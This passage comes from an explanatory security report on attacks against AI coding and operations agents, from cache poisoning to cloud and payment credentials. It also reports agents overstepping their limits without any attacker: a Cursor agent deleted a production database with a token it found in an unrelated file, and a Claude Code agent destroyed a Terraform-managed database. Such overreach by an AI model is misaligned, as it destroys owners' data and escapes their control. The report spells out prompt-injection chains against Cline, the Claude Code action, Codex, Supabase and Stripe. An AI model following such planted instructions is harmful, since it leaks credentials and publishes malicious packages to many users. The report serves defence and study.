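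**The author filter** starts the agent only for people the project already trusts. All nine attacks come from outsiders, so the agent never sees them, and the filter's perfect score is little evidence of the agent's own resistance. Isbarov and colleagues describe the filter as "refusing service rather than hardening the reviewer". An attacker who takes over a trusted contributor's account would pass it. A project that receives most of its code from strangers would lose much more than two tasks in five, since the agent would review almost nothing.

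The small number of runs calls for some caution about the failures. With no successes in five runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate, extends up to 43.4% (z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96 and n = 5). An attack that works one time in five would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but an attacker who could open ten pull requests would probably succeed with it at least once.

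Few of the failed attacks are likely to have success rates that high, though. More than fifty combinations of attack, workflow and model each gave the same result in all five runs. If many attacks worked some of the time, a few of those combinations should have produced mixed results. Untested attacks are a larger source of uncertainty, since the researchers chose the eleven attacks themselves and don't claim to have covered every method.

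GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow run before any job starts. Until the run is approved, the agent can't leak a key, waste money or write a misleading review. Approval doesn't restrict the agent afterwards, so the maintainer has to check for changes to instruction and settings files before approving.

For a small team with a few outside pull requests a month, that check takes little time. A popular library may prefer to let the agent run at once but withhold its permission to merge. The agent could still leak any credential it holds, but a stranger who tricked it into approving bad code would gain only a favourable comment, because a person would still have to read the code before accepting it.

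## Release credentials: from a hijacked job to a published package

Some pipeline jobs test software and also publish each new version to a registry such as npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, or to a marketplace for editor extensions. These jobs need a release credential, which lets them publish under the project's name.

That credential is more useful to an attacker than write access to a single repository, because a published version runs on every machine that installs it or updates to it. A package can include a script that runs during installation. An editor extension has all the permissions of the developer who uses it, and many developers let their editor update extensions automatically. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how attackers breached GitHub in May 2026 through a poisoned VS Code extension.

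Reusable actions spread code in the same way. A workflow usually names an action by a version tag, and anyone with enough access to the action's repository can move that tag to different code. In May 2026, attackers moved every tag of an action called issues-helper to a commit that read credentials from the runner's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026). Every workflow that used a tag would run the malicious code the next time it started. Only workflows pinned to the full identifier of a known good commit were safe.

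One compromised project can cause extensive damage. According to Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse*, attackers took over the repository of Trivy, a security scanner, and a follow-on attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines.

### Cline's triage agent and its nightly release

An agent with few permissions can endanger a release credential, as Cline's developers learned. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow to Cline's repository that used Anthropic's Claude Code action to answer new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and it copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

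The job seemed to hold little worth stealing. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the job could read the code and edit issues but could not push changes. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

The two workflows shared a cache. GitHub Actions lets a job save files, such as the libraries a project depends on, so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Jobs retrieve each saved entry by its key. Workflows on a repository's main branch shared one set of entries, and at that time any of them could add to it, even if its workflow file didn't include any caching. Cline's nightly job derived its key from the operating system name and a fingerprint of a public file listing the project's dependencies, so an outsider could work out the key.

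In cache poisoning, an attacker saves malicious files under a key that another job will request. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. Since November 2025 it has done this immediately instead of once a day, so an attacker can fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entry and save a poisoned one in its place within a single job.

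The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, set out the full attack:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and asks the agent to install a helper package.
2. The agent installs the package, and the package's install script runs on the runner. The model never sees what the script contains.
3. The script floods the cache and saves poisoned dependencies under the nightly job's key.
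4. The nightly job restores them, which lets the attacker's code run there and copy the publishing tokens.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He did not run the attack on the original.

The nightly tokens gave the same publishing access as the production ones. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, a similar registry, issue tokens to a publisher, and the same publisher released both versions of the extension. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used one package for both the nightly and production versions of its command-line program. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a nightly token could publish a production version from any computer without starting the production workflow.

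### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He received no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, the company removed the workflow and started replacing its tokens.

Cline replaced the tokens for both extension registries correctly, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that the team used to check its work showed no active tokens. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

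At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but a new install script added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, to the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. In that time people downloaded the altered package roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

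A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. The attacker could instead have used the same token to publish a program that stole every key on those 4,000 machines.

### How the attacker obtained the token

Cline has confirmed that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that its npm token was exposed and that a third party used the token after the failed attempt to replace it. Rizwan describes a route an attacker could take from the issue title to the token, but does not claim that this attacker took it.

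The rest is inference, though some of the evidence is good. Khan had earlier released a tool called Cacheract to demonstrate cache poisoning. When Cacheract malfunctions, a clean-up step at the end of the job fails without producing any output, which rarely happens otherwise. Khan found this failure in several of Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything about the flaw, so someone had probably poisoned the cache by then.

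How that person got in is less certain. Khan calls the triage agent "the most obvious path" but says the entry point is unclear. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the publisher of version 2.3.0 exploited the same flaw. A headline from the security company Socket, listed in the AI Incident Database, refers only to a "suspected" cache poisoning attack.

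Snyk's conclusion is probably right. The agent was open to anyone for seven weeks, and Aikido's PromptPwnd research had already publicly described the same kind of mistake. But neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue whose text redirected the agent. The case is therefore firm evidence of the harm a leftover release token can do, but weaker evidence that prompt injection started a real attack on a package.

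### The Claude Code action and its exchangeable identity

The action that Cline used had a more serious flaw of its own, which could have affected every project that relied on it. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported it to Anthropic in January 2026. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check meant to limit the action to people with write access also let through every GitHub App, a kind of program with its own identity on GitHub. The check treated apps as trustworthy because administrators normally install them. However, anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it.

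The action also checked that the user was human, but only when someone mentioned @claude. It skipped this second check in workflows that ran the agent automatically with a prepared prompt. An attacker could create an app and use it to open an issue, which let them feed text to an agent that was supposed to read only trusted input.

One such workflow sorted issues in Claude Code's own repository. Its author had allowed only one shell command and a few GitHub tools. But Claude Code runs some file-reading commands without approval, so planted text could lead the agent to read the job's environment variables and copy them into the public issue.

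Those variables included the means to prove the job's identity. GitHub can use a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC) to give a job a signed statement naming its workflow and repository. An outside service verifies the signature and grants access, so the job needs no stored password. Anthropic's server exchanged this statement for a token that allowed changes to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflows. A stranger who copied the variables from a job that only sorted issues could therefore request the statement, make the same exchange and gain write access to the code.

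Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the Claude Code action's repository. An attacker could have changed the action's source there and reached the projects that use it. RyotaK writes that this would have compromised every user of the action, which is slightly too strong, because a workflow pinned to an earlier commit would not have run the new code. He shows a test commit made through the flaw, but he did not carry out the attack on other projects.

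He also found a route that did not need an app. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any GitHub user start the agent, and an attacker could use it to steal a token that could edit issues. The attacker would then wait for a trusted person to start a second agent by mentioning @claude in a new issue, and would change the issue's text before that agent fetched it. The second agent would trust the altered issue, and its job held the exchangeable identity.

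Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 scale. It fixed the faulty check in four days, between 12 and 16 January, but fixing the related problems took several rounds from February to April. Version 1.0.94 of the action includes all the fixes. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow has started. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

### From Codex's issue labeller towards npm

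*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex repository. Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse of the security company Depi, who call themselves Worty and Madder, published it in November 2026. The attack began with the issue-labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues had also reported, and the two wanted to know how far an attacker could go from there. Their target was the official Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month.

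Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the steps:

1. Text in an issue leads the Codex agent to run shell commands inside its sandbox.
2. The commands reach the runner's own programs through debugging channels in the shared temporary folder. The sandbox blocks ordinary network connections but leaves these channels open.
3. The attacker reads two tokens from the memory of one of those programs, although neither token was in the agent's environment.
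4. With these tokens, the attacker poisons a cache entry for a build job that has more permissions. That job restores a malicious file and runs it during its tests.
5. The attacker creates a fake release. When a maintainer deletes it, a workflow prepared by the attacker starts and obtains an identity that npm accepts for publishing.

Worty and Madder write that they gained control of the real package's publishing pipeline, not a test environment. In Antipov's more limited account, Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not show that it could publish a malicious version of Codex. Depi also tested the sandbox escape in a mode that lets the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only mode. The whole chain is still unproven against OpenAI's actual settings.

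OpenAI fixed the workflow and replaced the agent with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. This stops the attack at its first step. The company paid an initial $1,000, and Codex users did not need to update anything.

### How a minor job influences a release

In all three projects, the job that read strangers' text had no permission to publish, but an attacker could use it to gain further access. In Cline and Codex, the job could change a cache that a job with more permissions relied on. In the Claude Code action, it could obtain an identity that Anthropic's server would exchange for write access.

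A shared working folder creates the same weakness, as Meged found when he left instructions in one stage of an OpenAI pipeline for an agent in the next. The weakness can also exist on a developer's own machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. Git usually ignores the folder that contains this copy, so reviewers may not see the change. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered copy runs outside the sandbox.

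A maintainer who checks each job's permissions separately will miss these connections. For each job that handles outside text, the maintainer also has to list what it can write and find out which other jobs read it. The table shows where four restrictions would have interrupted the attacks:

| Restriction | Cline | Claude Code action | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Poisoned files never reach the nightly job | No effect | Poisoned files never reach the build job |
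| Release jobs accept nothing an agent could have written | Nightly job downloads clean dependencies | No effect, because the attacker changes the code directly | Works only if the rule also covers the build job |
| Short-lived identity instead of a stored token | No npm token is left to use on 17 February | No effect, because the attacker steals the means to request an identity | Already in use, and the last step aims to obtain it |
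| Protected environment for releases | Nightly job gets its tokens only after approval | No effect on a direct change to the code | npm identity is withheld until someone approves |

The Claude Code action needed a different restriction. A job that reads strangers' text should not be able to request an identity that another service will exchange for write access. If the job must have an identity, the service can return a token that only allows editing issues. Requiring review before anyone changes the main branch or moves a version tag would also have hindered an attacker.

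### Separating the caches

GitHub has already made part of this change by default. Since June 2026, workflows that outsiders can trigger have had read-only access to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This default would have blocked the third step of the attack on Cline. It also makes Depi's fourth step depend on the workflow's other permissions.

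The default depends on the event that starts a workflow, not on the text the agent reads, so scheduled workflows can still write to the cache. For example, an agent that goes through the day's new issues every night reads text from strangers in a job that can poison the cache. In September GitHub added a setting called cache-mode, which *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a least-privilege control. Maintainers can use it to restrict cache access for a single workflow or job, including a scheduled one.

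Release jobs can also avoid the cache altogether. Cline removed it from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, as Khan had recommended, so those jobs now take a few minutes longer. The same reasoning applies to other files that jobs pass to one another, such as stored build results. This rule has to cover more than the final publishing job, because in the Codex chain Depi aimed its poisoned entry at a build job and planned to work towards a release from there.

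### Publishing without a stored token

In trusted publishing, a project tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, it presents a signed OIDC statement from GitHub, and the registry accepts the new version if the repository and workflow match. The permission expires soon afterwards. Cline now publishes to npm only this way.

If Cline had adopted trusted publishing earlier and disabled publishing with ordinary tokens, there would have been no npm token for attackers to steal in January or for the team to forget in February. The Trivy attackers benefited from a similar lapse, using tokens that still worked weeks after the theft. Trusted publishing also attaches a signed record to each version, linking it to a particular workflow run and commit. A version without that record, such as one published with an old token, should make users suspicious.

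But an attacker who controls the publishing job while it runs can still publish packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. They poisoned a cache through an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow and took the OIDC token from the runner's memory. Rapid7, a security company, explains that they used TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing identity and never modified the publishing workflow. npm therefore had no reason to reject the versions. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected.

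### Requiring a person's approval

A protected environment on GitHub holds back a job's secrets until a named reviewer approves the run. If npm accepted an identity only from that environment, the fake release in Depi's chain would not be enough by itself to publish a package. But the reviewer has to notice that the run is unexpected. In a case like Cline's, a reviewer who approved the usual nightly release would have seen nothing wrong, because the malicious files were in the cache, not the code.

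A nightly release that waits for approval is also no longer automatic. Khan's alternative is to publish nightly versions under a separate package name and publisher account, with credentials that work only there. An attacker who stole a nightly token could then harm only the people who test nightly versions, and the maintainers could require approval only for production releases.

npm has added a check at a later point, called staged publishing. A workflow can submit a version, but the registry holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that the workflow never has a key that can publish by itself. This would have stopped a hijacked TanStack job from releasing anything unless a maintainer also approved the new versions. It is optional,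 however, and InfoQ notes that projects have adopted it unevenly.

Some defences work even after a bad version is public. npm version 12 no longer runs install scripts by default, which would have kept Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw but would not stop malicious code in the program itself. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days before it suggests a new version. Cline withdrew its altered release after eight hours, so with this delay, a project that relied on Dependabot for updates would not have received it.

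## Cloud accounts and production databases

A developer's laptop or a build job often holds a key to the cloud account where the finished program runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out storage, computers and databases, which customers manage by sending requests over the internet. Any program that has a key with enough permissions can copy a company's customer records, start hundreds of machines or delete the company's website.

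### What a cloud credential controls

A company's cloud account typically contains stored files, machines that run the company's programs, and a secrets store for the passwords and keys those programs use. It also keeps logs, which record errors and sometimes text that customers typed. The company pays for everything that runs in the account.

The account's permission system, which AWS calls Identity and Access Management (IAM), determines what each credential can do. A policy lists actions and the resources they apply to, such as reading files from one storage folder. A role is an identity with its own policies, and a person or program can take on the role to receive temporary credentials. A credential may also allow changes to the permission system itself, and anyone who can edit policies freely can give themselves access to the rest of the account.

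On a developer's machine, an agent usually gets its cloud credentials from a profile saved for AWS's command-line program. The developer names a profile when connecting an MCP server, and AWS warns that many developers pick their own administrator role or even a production role. An agent with a shell can also use a saved profile without an MCP server.

An agent that runs in the cloud normally uses the role attached to its machine or hosting service. (Azure calls this a managed identity, and Google Cloud calls it a service account.) Nobody has to store a key, but all the agent's tools share the role's permissions unless the developer writes code to separate them.

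Cloud providers also offer their own MCP servers. In May 2026, AWS (2026) made its main server generally available, with a single tool that can call any AWS API. This covers more than 15,000 operations, according to AWS, and the server runs them with the developer's existing permissions.

A month later, AWS (2026) let agents use several accounts and roles in one session by naming a profile with each command. Before that, a developer had to stop the session and restart the server to change accounts, which was inconvenient but kept test and production accounts apart. AWS says the new method leaves no risk of a command reaching the wrong account, but that holds only if the agent names the right profile. An agent could now read a planted instruction in a test account's logs and act on it in the production account.

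### Four payoffs

An attacker can steal data by having the agent copy files into storage that the attacker rents from the same provider. A firewall that allows connections to AWS may not detect the transfer, for the same reason that Copilot's firewall let stolen credentials leave through GitHub. AWS recommends a "data perimeter", a set of rules that let the company's credentials reach only trusted resources from expected networks.

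A single request can delete a database, and sometimes its backups too.

The attacker can also spend the owner's money by starting expensive machines, for example to mine cryptocurrency. A spending alert helps only after some charges have accrued.

An attacker can do the most lasting damage by getting the agent to grant new permissions. The agent's own credentials may expire within an hour, but if it can create a new user or let an outside account take on a role, the attacker can return after the session ends, even if the agent's original key is cancelled. This resembles the attack on Amp, in which the agent edited its own settings, except that the new permissions apply to a whole company's systems. Few coding tasks require changing permissions, so that ability is a good one to remove first.

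### The Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025 an attacker tried to use developers' own agents to destroy their data by compromising the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had too much access. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

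According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the code ran when a developer opened the extension, and it tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. Press reports at the time said the code carried a prompt telling the agent to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. Many people who install an AWS tool have an AWS profile saved on the same machine, so the agent could have had the access it needed.

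AWS distributed the malicious version to users, but a syntax error kept the code from working. After inspecting the code, AWS concluded that the code had not changed any services or customer environments. The inspection is better evidence than a lack of complaints, because every copy contained the same error. Because the prompt never reached the agent, we can't tell from this incident whether the agent would have obeyed.

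The attacker's code was already on the machine and tried to start the agent with a prompt of its own, so this was not an indirect injection either. The code could have deleted files without an agent, but an agent saves the attacker some work because it can find out which resources each victim has and choose suitable commands.

AWS replaced the token, released a clean version and told users to remove 1.84.0 and any copies derived from it. AWS has also fixed a weakness in the Amazon Q plugins for four code editors that let a trusted project's configuration run commands automatically, according to its *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026).

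### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase hosts databases for app developers. Its databases use Postgres, an open-source system with a feature called row-level security, which lets a developer write rules about which rows of a table each user may see or change. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack in which an agent was exempt from those rules. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post from a vendor of access-control software, lists the three roles involved:

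| Who | What the database role allowed |
|---|---|
| Customer | Create their own support ticket and messages |
| Support worker | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent in Cursor | Run any query on any table |

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for the developer's AI agent, Cursor. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, it reads the instructions and looks up a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services. It then adds the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can read them.

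The attacker needed only the support form, because the database carried both the instructions to the agent and the tokens back to the attacker. If the agent had used the support worker's role, it could still have read the tickets, but its query for the tokens would have failed.

Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which reports that no customer was known to have suffered a leak through MCP and denies that MCP bypasses row-level security. The denial is correct in a narrow sense, because Postgres did enforce its rules, but the agent had connected with a role that is exempt from them. A developer who relied on those rules to protect the tokens would have been just as exposed.

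Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions in the data, and had experimented with using a second model to detect dangerous content. It said these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and advised developers never to connect an agent directly to production data. It also acknowledged that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database to use instead.

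In an earlier version of the server's documentation, Supabase told developers not to connect the server to production. In a later version, it allows this when a task requires evidence from production, provided that the developer limits the server to one project, turns on read-only mode and enables only the necessary groups of tools. The later advice is more realistic, since some faults appear only with real data, but it makes these settings more important. Supabase recommends them but doesn't turn them on for everyone. If the developer doesn't choose a project, the server can reach every project in the organisation.

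In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a Postgres user that cannot write. Willison points out that the agent could not have added the tokens to the ticket in this mode, so the demonstration would have failed at its last step. But as with GitHub's read-only mode, the agent could still have read the tokens and perhaps sent them out through another tool.

Supabase has also added a confirmation form that appears before the server runs SQL it recognises as destructive. This is weaker than read-only mode because some MCP clients don't support the form, others can answer it automatically, and a developer can switch it off. Supabase warns that the check may also miss some destructive commands.

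A developer can bring the agent's access closer to what the task requires by giving it a dedicated database role. A role that can read only the ticket tables would protect the tokens even if the agent obeyed every instruction in a ticket. Someone has to create that role and update it as the database changes, which may be why developers so often use the powerful role they already have.

### Deletions without an attacker

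The following two cases show how much an agent could destroy with the credentials it had. Neither was a prompt injection, and both agents were trying to do their users' work.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays Crane's account. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an API token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

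Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could do anything else. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, but this one covered his whole account. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token had not made the difference obvious.

Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

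The other case happened two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata, who was responsible for the course platform, describes asking Claude Code to set up a different website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

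He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform duplicated existing resources. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates. While it was working, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything in that file, which described the real course platform.

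The database disappeared along with its automatic snapshots. AWS found one snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours later. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. He called the incident his own fault, and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

In both cases the owner got the data back only because the provider had a copy the agent couldn't access. An attacker who redirected either agent could have made it send the same requests, and could also have copied the data first.

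### Permission controls for agents

After the PocketOS incident, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argued in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent should have its own account, minimal permissions and a separate audit trail. AWS now supports much of this, though some of the controls are easy to bypass.

AWS marks every request that comes through one of its managed MCP servers, and a policy can check for the mark. A company can therefore let a developer delete stored files but block the deletion when the request comes through one of these servers. The agent can't forge or remove the mark, because AWS adds it after receiving the request.

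An agent with a shell can avoid it, though, by running an ordinary AWS command, which sends the request straight to AWS without passing through the MCP server. The request then lacks the mark, so the rule against deletion doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this and recommends limiting the role itself, which works whether or not the request goes through the server. Since Claude Code and Kiro both have shells, the mark alone is not a reliable defence for them. The mark does help a company distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's in its logs, but only if it has turned on the optional logging of "data events", the category that includes these requests.

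Several other controls limit the role:

- A permission boundary sets the most that a role can ever allow. A security team can attach one to each role meant for agents, so that a developer who later adds too many permissions does no harm.
- A service control policy sets a similar maximum for everyone in an account or group of accounts.
- A session policy narrows a role for one set of temporary credentials. The agent can do only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the role can read and delete files and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read.

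Session policies suit companies that write their own agents, because ordinary code can request a narrower credential before each tool call. That code must be outside the model's control, because an agent that has a shell with access to the original role can request a new credential without the session policy.

Developers who use an off-the-shelf agent generally can't add such code. AWS advises their companies to create narrow roles for agents and attach permission boundaries to them. But a developer still chooses which role to put in the MCP configuration, and the boundaries don't limit an agent that uses a different role.

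### Diagnosing one failing service

Suppose the small shop's checkout service starts rejecting orders, and the developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent has to read the service's settings and logs, and the logs can include text from strangers. For example, if the service logs the full details of each failed order, anyone can plant instructions there by writing them in an order's delivery notes.

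The developer's usual role allows far more than this job requires:

| Resource | Typical developer role | Role for this diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout service's logs | Read and delete | Read |
| Checkout service's settings | Read and change | Read |
| Other services' logs and settings | Read and change | No access |
| Secret store | Read | No access |
| Customer database and stored files | Read, change and delete | No access |
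| New machines and databases | Create | No access |
| Users, roles and policies | Often create and change | No access |
| Backups and deletion protection | Change | No access |

The harmless-looking row for permission to read settings needs attention first, because many services keep passwords among their settings and this permission can reveal the database password. The developer should move any passwords to the secret store and leave only their names in the settings.

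The developer then starts the agent in a sandbox that contains temporary credentials for the narrow role and no other profiles. Otherwise the agent might find a stronger credential elsewhere on the machine, as an agent did at PocketOS.

Even if the agent obeys the instructions in the delivery notes, it can't reach the customer database, start machines or create a new user. It could still leak customers' details from the logs if it has a way to send them out, so the shop should record as few of them as possible. It could also give a false diagnosis, such as a claim that the service will work again once the database is open to the public, so the developer has to check the diagnosis before making any changes.

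**The shop can also limit the damage from a mistake in the role itself.** If production runs in a separate cloud account from development and testing, a credential for the test account doesn't work on the live shop unless someone has set up access between the two accounts. Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete the database until someone turns the protection off. This stops many accidents, but a role that can both turn it off and delete the database needs only one extra request. The permission to turn it off should belong to a different role, which the developer rarely uses and never gives to an agent.

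Backups need the same separation. The shop can copy them to a third account where neither the agent's role nor the developer's usual role can delete anything. It also has to check that the copies work. After his own loss, the operator of the DataTalks.Club platform automated a nightly test that restores the latest backup and runs a simple query on it.

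## Payment accounts and wallets

An agent can have two kinds of authority over money. A business that accepts payments has an account with a payment company such as Stripe, and an agent with a key to that account can issue refunds, create coupons, send invoices and set up payment pages. A buyer has a card or a cryptocurrency wallet, and an agent connected to it can spend the buyer's money.

When an agent holds a merchant's key, an attacker usually has to be a customer to profit, because a refund goes back to the card that paid and a coupon only lowers the price of an order. An attacker only has to be the recipient of a payment when the agent can spend from a card or wallet. A card company can sometimes reverse a payment after a dispute, but a completed cryptocurrency transfer normally comes back only if the recipient returns it.

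### What Stripe's tools let an agent do

Stripe runs an official MCP server. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends installing it through a plugin that configures the connection automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, lists 23 tools that the server offers to Claude. Eleven of them only read or search, for example to list customers or retrieve the account balance. The other twelve create or change something. An attacker could use some of these tools as follows:

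| Tool | What an attacker could gain | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a refund | Keeps the goods and gets the money back | Only if the customer agrees to pay again |
| Create a coupon | A large discount | Yes, until someone uses it |
| Create a price and a payment link | Goods far below their real price | Yes, until the shop ships the order |
| Update a dispute | A weaker reply from the shop to a false complaint | Perhaps not after the bank has decided |
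| Cancel a subscription | Nothing directly, but the shop loses income | Usually only if the customer signs up again |
| List customers | Personal data, if the agent has a way to send it out | No |

The planted text can come from the Stripe account itself. *mcp-stripe* (2026), an audit by the security company Snyk of a downloadable skill for this server, warns that customer names, invoice descriptions and other fields filled in by users could contain instructions. Buyers type their own names at checkout, so an agent connected only to Stripe can read a stranger's text and issue a refund in the same session.

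### Restricted keys and test mode

A developer can connect an agent with the account's secret key, which has broad access, or with a restricted key. Stripe's *Why does my API key have limited access?* recommends restricted keys that cover only what an integration requires. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, each permission on such a key allows certain requests, and every request that Stripe's API accepts belongs to at least one permission. A developer could create a key that can only read payments. Stripe's *restricted api keys* notes that restricted keys help only if the developer sets the permissions on each one.

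The developer may also be able to limit which tools the agent can use. In 2025, Stripe published a version of the server that let developers name the tools to load, although the first set-up command in its instructions used the secret key and loaded every tool. Leaving out the refund tool protects less than removing the refund permission from the key, because an agent with a shell could find the secret key and send a refund request straight to Stripe. Stripe would reject that request if the key lacked the permission.

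A key's permissions control which types of request an agent can make. A customer-service agent whose key allows refunds can refund a $5 order or a $500 order, so limiting refund amounts requires a separate check outside the model.

For most programming work, the agent doesn't need access to real money. Stripe issues separate keys for test mode and live mode, and a key for one cannot access the customers, products or payments in the other. The small shop's agent can create a test order of three items, apply the discount, check the total and refund the order without moving real money. If the developer wants the agent to examine the customer's actual order, a live key that can only read payments is enough.

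A test key doesn't help if the live key is also on the machine. The PocketOS agent, for instance, deleted a production database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

### A coupon requested by text message

In July 2025, a few weeks after its demonstration against Supabase, General Analysis published an attack in which a text message led Claude to create a $50,000 Stripe coupon. AI Era's *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack* describes a business owner who has connected Claude Desktop to Stripe and to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The attacker knows only the business's phone number.

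The researchers first sent a plain request for the coupon below a thank-you note from a customer. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the request as unusual and prompted the owner to confirm it. The researchers then learned from the iMessage connector's public source code how it labels each message with its sender and date. They imitated those labels within a single text message so that it looked like a conversation in which the owner had already agreed to the coupon and told Claude to create it, which Claude did immediately.

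AI Era blames the connector, which passed its own labels and the customer's words to the model together, and recommends keeping them apart. Separating them would make the forgery harder, but the separation can't be complete because the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens. In *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter reported that ChatGPT followed an instruction inside a data field even though the data was correctly formatted.

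AI Era also concludes that a forged conversation can defeat human confirmation. The first time, the owner was protected by a question from the model in the chat, and a forged conversation can defeat that kind of confirmation. It can't defeat the dialog that Claude Desktop shows by default before every tool call, because the harness shows it regardless of how the model interprets the conversation. A forum commenter quotes General Analysis's advice never to turn on automatic confirmation for high-risk tools, so the demonstration probably assumed that the owner had turned it on.

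Several commenters dismissed the attack as staged. Nobody had found a real business with this arrangement, and General Analysis sells a product that guards MCP tools. One of the finders, posting as rhavaeis, replied that the specific combination of iMessage and Stripe didn't matter, because an attacker who can send a message can reach whatever else the owner has connected, such as email or a calendar. That is a fair answer about the model's weakness, but the damage still depends on which tools are connected and what they are allowed to do. Another commenter suggested treating the agent like an employee who can grant up to a set amount alone and has someone to ask about anything larger.

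No money changed hands, and a real attacker could have used the coupon only at that business. According to AI Era, Andrew Bullen of Stripe used the case in a March 2026 talk as an example of a "lethal bifecta", which combines untrusted content with a sensitive write action. The term is his counterpart to Willison's "lethal trifecta".

### A $3 licence for a fake library

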